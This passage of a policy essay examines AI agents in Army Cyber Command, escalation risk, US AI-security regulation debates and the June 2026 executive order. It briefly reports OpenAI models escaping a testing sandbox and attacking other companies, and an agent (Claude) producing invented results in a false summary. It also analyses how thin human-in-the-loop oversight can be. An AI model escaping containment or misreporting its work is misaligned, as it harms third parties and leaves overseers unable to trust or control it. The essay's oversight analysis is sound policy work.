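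Army Cyber Command has been building other agents itself. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, which began with nearly a dozen people under a colonel. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the task force started with a few jobs, such as data engineer, and by October had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents train in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. People check their work and retrain them, and over time the command has let them work on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.

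Eubank said the command gives each agent narrow permissions at first, as it would a new human operator, and widens them as the agent improves. For now, a human is involved in all of the agents' work, and staff review daily and weekly what the agents could do alone, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Eubank said the guardrails draw on what people have learned about attacking and defending networks, but gave no example of an agent carrying out an attack.

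### Escalation and oversight

An agent's mistake on the Army's own network can cause an outage, but a mistake on a foreign network could start a crisis. Spying and preparing to cause damage often begin with the same kind of intrusion, so the targeted country has to guess the intruder's purpose. An agent might also spread to a system its operators never meant to touch, and the other government would have no way of knowing that this was an accident. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the risk of escalation as a disadvantage of attacking. Preemption, which Pugh and Wong raised in March 2025, would add to that risk because the United States would be acting on a prediction.

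Such accidents have already happened outside the military. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during testing and attacked other companies, despite OpenAI's steps to contain them. Just Security, which analyzed the incident, considers it inevitable that people will deliberately deploy highly capable AI systems for offensive operations. Eubank says none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point", and credits tight limits on what they may do. That is encouraging, but the record covers only about six months, and Eubank plans to reduce the guardrails gradually.

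Keeping a human in the loop is a limited safeguard. The operators in the Chinese campaign approved every major step, but in Anthropic's example they spent minutes reviewing hours of work. In Microsoft's phishing trial, people given a wrong verdict by AI often accepted it. Claude's invented results show that an agent's summary can be false, and an American officer who approves an attack based on such a summary could make the same mistake.

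Pugh acknowledged part of this problem when discussing defense in the August 2025 interview. Pugh warned of "a potential risk" without human oversight and suggested that AI flag flaws in code for a person to review before anyone patches them. Pugh hasn't publicly addressed escalation on offense or said which decisions a person must make there. After the April exercise, Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale for how much freedom agents should have as the threat grows, but he was talking about defending the Army's networks.

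## Rules that address misuse without hindering defenders

Pugh's views on regulation date from his time at R Street, and he set out most of them with Wong. The argument has four steps:

1. Defenders already depend on AI.
2. Broad rules on AI can restrict defenders' tools by accident.
3. Adversaries will use AI whatever rules the United States adopts.
4. Rules should therefore target probable harms, and most should be voluntary.

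If defenders need AI and attackers ignore the law, lawmakers should avoid taking AI away from defenders. This doesn't show that rules should be voluntary, because a binding law that exempts security software would also let defenders keep using AI. In the R Street Institute's 2025 papers, Pugh and Wong suggest two other reasons to prefer voluntary rules: guidance can adapt as the technology changes, and compliance work takes time that security teams could spend on defense. Both are reasonable, though they apply to almost any regulation.

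### Anomaly detection in critical infrastructure

An electricity substation might use an AI anomaly detector that learns which computers normally send commands to the circuit breakers and blocks commands from any other. Lawmakers worried about AI running the grid might require a regulator to approve every AI system that can act in critical infrastructure, and to approve it again after each change. That rule would cover the detector, which has to retrain whenever the utility adds equipment. If each approval took six months, the utility would have to either run a detector that blocks commands from its own new equipment or switch off the automatic blocking, while attackers would face no such delay.

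The term "critical infrastructure" makes such accidents more likely. According to the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, it can cover nearly anything under current US policy, so a rule written for power stations could apply far more widely.

Laws that have hindered defenders are harder to find. In January 2025 Wong and Pugh wrote in the R Street Institute's paper that "some proposals" had inadvertently limited AI in cybersecurity, but they didn't name any. Two months later they described the danger only as something to avoid. Even the European Union's AI Act, an obvious candidate, should not subject a pure intrusion detector to its high-risk rules. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains that the act classes AI in energy grids and transport as high-risk, but the act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as the safety components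 that trigger those rules.

That exemption suggests that careful drafting can solve much of the problem. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law recommends writing rules about outcomes instead of tools, with exceptions for security where appropriate. For the substation, a rule could forbid any automated system, AI or not, from cutting power to customers without a person's approval. The detector could still block suspicious commands.

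The clearest case of a broad restriction hurting defenders came in June 2026, after Pugh had left R Street, under an administration that opposes heavy AI regulation. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, a closely related version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic understood the order to cover foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees, and disabled both models for everyone. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter against the restrictions. Defenders had already benefited from the earlier Mythos Preview, which Mozilla used to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in a single version of Firefox. The government later revoked the controls.

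This supports Pugh's warning, with one difference. The order was an export control on two general-purpose models, and it left ordinary anomaly detection alone.

### From the 2023 order to the 2025 proposals

President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War emergency law, to require developers of powerful AI models to report to the Commerce Department on how they protected those models. In the R Street Institute's response, Pugh and Chang asked which developers had to report, what penalties they faced, who would see the information and whether the government could use it against them. They also pointed out that the government had suffered security lapses of its own. This objection is serious because a central file on how every laboratory guards its models would be very useful to a foreign spy.

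Pugh and Chang were more positive about testing. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for red-teaming AI systems, and they thought the standards would help if kept voluntary. They also praised the voluntary safety commitments the Biden administration had already obtained from industry. Pugh called White House support "important" for getting Congress to act, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Order Puts Agencies Front and Center in Building Safeguards*.

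By March 2025 Pugh and Wong were calling the same order "heavy-handed", but they did not explain what had turned out to be more burdensome than Pugh expected in 2023. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 suggests the opposite. It would have carried out the reporting requirement for models trained with 10²⁶ operations, a threshold meant to catch only the largest. Withers (2025) calls the requirement relatively limited in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Developers would have had to share their red-teaming results, but they could have decided how much testing to do and how well to do it.

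The 2025 proposals are more specific about what should replace such orders. Wong and Pugh wanted NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to define what security researchers may do with AI. A researcher who uses an AI agent to look for flaws in a bank's website without permission may be breaking federal hacking law, even if they report every flaw to the bank. Pugh and Wong hoped that clearer guidelines would let researchers work "without fear of liability". Guidelines alone can't do that, because neither agency can change the criminal law or stop a company from suing.

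Pugh and Wong also asked NIST to set risk-tolerance parameters for AI in important systems, which would help organizations decide where to keep a human in charge. A hospital might let software disconnect billing computers automatically if it is wrong no more than once in a hundred times. Pugh and Wong gave no numbers. Choosing them would take most of the effort, since the right error rate depends on how much harm a mistake or an undetected intruder could do.

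Because those costs differ between industries, Pugh and Wong wanted CISA to develop separate frameworks for sectors such as energy, finance and transportation, working with the agencies that oversee them. A utility has to worry about attackers disrupting the grid, while a bank might worry more about attackers evading its fraud detection. The frameworks would recommend good practices and "should not serve as compliance exercises".

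For open-source AI, Pugh and Wong proposed a security checklist instead of licensing or certification, and liability protection that varied with risk. The developer of a low-risk model, such as a teaching tool, would get broad protection from lawsuits if someone else misused it. They didn't say how much protection the developer of a model that can write exploits should get, or who would sort models into tiers. That gap matters because few people worry that teaching tools will be used in cyberattacks. Withers also favors safe harbors for cheaper or open models, but within a federal law that would hold developers of the most advanced models to a standard of reasonable care.

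### Binding rules that Pugh accepts

Pugh has long supported one large binding law, a national privacy and data security law. In June 2024 he urged the House task force to pursue one that would override state and local laws, protect consumers' rights and be simple enough for small companies to follow. In March 2025 Pugh and Wong added that the law should contain no AI-specific provisions and should draw on the laws of states such as Texas, not those of the European Union. About 20 states had privacy laws by then. A national law would protect people in the other states, but it could weaken protection in states with stricter laws.

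The proposal directly affects cyber defense because it would require companies to secure the data that attackers want. But Pugh and Wong oppose rigid data-minimization rules, which limit how much personal data a company may collect and keep. They are concerned because AI needs data. An anomaly detector, for example, does need a long record of normal activity. However, attackers cannot steal records that a company has deleted. A law could let companies keep security logs while making them delete old customer files.

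Pugh supports a privacy law even though criminals will ignore that too, because it would bind the companies that hold the data. The claim that adversaries ignore American rules is therefore an argument only against rules meant to restrain adversaries, not against security requirements for software makers or utilities. Wong and Pugh seem to accept this for cybersecurity in general. In their January paper, they suggest that Congress let a body such as the Office of the National Cyber Director set baseline security and incident-reporting rules to replace requirements that overlap or conflict.

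Pugh and Wong were also open to restrictions on foreign AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Citing leaked chat histories and weak safeguards, Pugh and Wong urged the government to explore "necessary restrictions on foreign AI models like DeepSeek". But in the same comments they argued against blanket bans and praised Microsoft for running R1 on isolated servers, where researchers could test it without exposing sensitive data.

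The two positions are compatible if the restriction covers DeepSeek's own online service, which receives whatever its users type. Banning downloads of the model would do much less, since a Chinese hacker could still run it and only Americans would lose it. Pugh and Wong didn't make this distinction. By July 2026, the Trump administration was moving toward its own restrictions. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, with the stated aim of protecting American investment in AI.

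### Whether adversaries can ignore US rules

Pugh's premise is weakest for attackers who use American services such as Claude or ChatGPT. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned show that many attackers relied on these services even though they had other options. Account bans can't stop attackers who download an open-weight model.

Open models are improving fast. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of CSET cite GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that early research suggests may match the latest American models at cybersecurity. CSIS found that, by most assessments, China will have models like Mythos within a year, if it doesn't already.

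The security startup Aisle claimed that cheap open models could already do some of what made Mythos Preview alarming. All eight models it tested detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so they didn't have to search the whole operating system. Recognizing a flaw is also easier than writing an exploit for it, and Aisle sells help with repairing flaws.

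Pugh's premise is therefore probably right over a few years but partly wrong over a few months. The National Academies reached a similar view in 2026. Controlling access to the leading models, limiting their distribution and restricting hardware exports may slow the spread of offensive capabilities, but these measures are unlikely to last.

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws during it. If they repaired 5% of the remaining known flaws each week (an invented rate), 81% would still be open after four weeks (0.95⁴), about 26% after six months, and about 7% after a year. Some old systems will never be repaired. Still, at that rate a month's delay would achieve little, while a year's would make a large difference.

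Seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Withers judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. He thought this could reverse, partly because the best AI is expensive to run. If a thorough AI search costs $10,000 per system, a company with 1,000 systems must spend $10 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick ten and spend $100,000. The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term because repairs are slow. They think defenders could gain the advantage later, since defenders can see their own networks in a way that attackers can't.

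Several analysts doubt that blocking access to models is worth the effort. One writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 at home. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that restrictions concentrate control in a few companies and draw money away from strengthening systems. Ji and Lohn call access controls a temporary solution at best, and the National Academies say something similar. The disagreement is over whether a temporary delay is worth the drawbacks.

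These analysts support Pugh's premise but don't share his confidence in light regulation. Ji and Lohn want the federal government to lead by measuring the country's exposure, testing systems under attack and shortening recovery times. They also say Washington has cut CISA's resources. Five of Wong and Pugh's January recommendations assign work to CISA, so those cuts would weaken even a mostly voluntary program.

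One compromise is to give defenders the strongest models first. Withers suggests letting the maintainers of critical software use a powerful tool before its general release, and IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes how government could help. This serves Pugh's aim better than denying everyone access. Someone must still decide who counts as a defender, and a small water utility could easily get access later than the big banks.

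### Weak incentives

Voluntary guidance works poorly when the organization that ignores it doesn't bear the damage. If a software company sells a hospital a flawed program, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm from a break-in. Withers gives the example of 13 "unforgivable" types of vulnerability that the nonprofit MITRE listed in 2007, which were so common and well documented that no competent developer should have allowed them. Most were still on MITRE's list of persistent, dangerous weaknesses in 2025. The National Academies draw a similar lesson from the early internet, where security improved after major incidents led to regulation, reporting requirements and cyber insurance.

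Pugh and Wong accepted this reasoning for personal data. They wrote that because only some sectors have data security requirements, some companies probably protect sensitive data inadequately. They didn't explain why companies would secure AI systems any better without requirements.

The best reply is that AI developers already cooperate. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, most leading developers have agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before launch. These agreements give outsiders some check on the companies' safety claims, and the government can arrange them faster than Congress can pass a law.

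But competition can weaken voluntary promises. Withers found that Google DeepMind released its most powerful models months before publishing detailed cyber evaluations, and that xAI released Grok 4 more than a month before publishing its safety documentation. He thinks voluntary access is commendable but not enough, and wants Congress to let a government body require evaluations of the most advanced models.

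A bipartisan bill introduced in 2026 would move in that direction by subjecting developers of frontier models to audits by licensed outside organizations, with civil penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The trade group NetChoice objected that the audits could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Pugh and Chang had a similar worry in 2023 about what the government would do with companies' reports. Pugh's anomaly-detection example hardly applies to this bill, because the audits would cover developers of frontier models, not a utility monitoring its own network.

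### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may help it choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licensing system.

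The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. Prosecutors must prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers.

The order's voluntary cooperation with industry and help for defenders resemble what Pugh and Wong recommended, though neither of their 2025 papers asked for more prosecutions. The resemblance doesn't show that they influenced the order, or that Pugh supports it. The order also omits several of their proposals. It sets no risk-tolerance parameters and gives open-source developers no liability protection. It makes the federal hacking law a priority for prosecutors without giving security researchers the clarity Pugh and Wong wanted.

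Critics of the executive order mostly think it does too little. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the order is unlikely to change how developers behave, since the largest ones had already agreed to government testing. A leaked draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, but the White House shortened this after technology executives objected. At the repair rate assumed earlier, about four-fifths of known flaws would still be open after 30 days. Defenders may get more time while only trusted partners have access to the model, but the order sets no minimum for that period.

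Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, are more favorable. Ferren sees the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start, but warns that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. School districts and water plants struggle to install repairs, and many are in more danger from basic security lapses than from anything AI discovers. Nguyen worries that the definition of a covered model could be so narrow that dangerous models escape review, or so broad that the government runs out of qualified people to test them. The second concern suggests that Pugh's warning about broad rules applies even to a voluntary one.

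The administration didn't rely on voluntary measures for long. It imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same month.

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that it coordinates repairs but mostly can't order companies to make them, and that at the launch the White House hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A list of unrepaired flaws in essential systems would be valuable to any attacker who stole it. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first.
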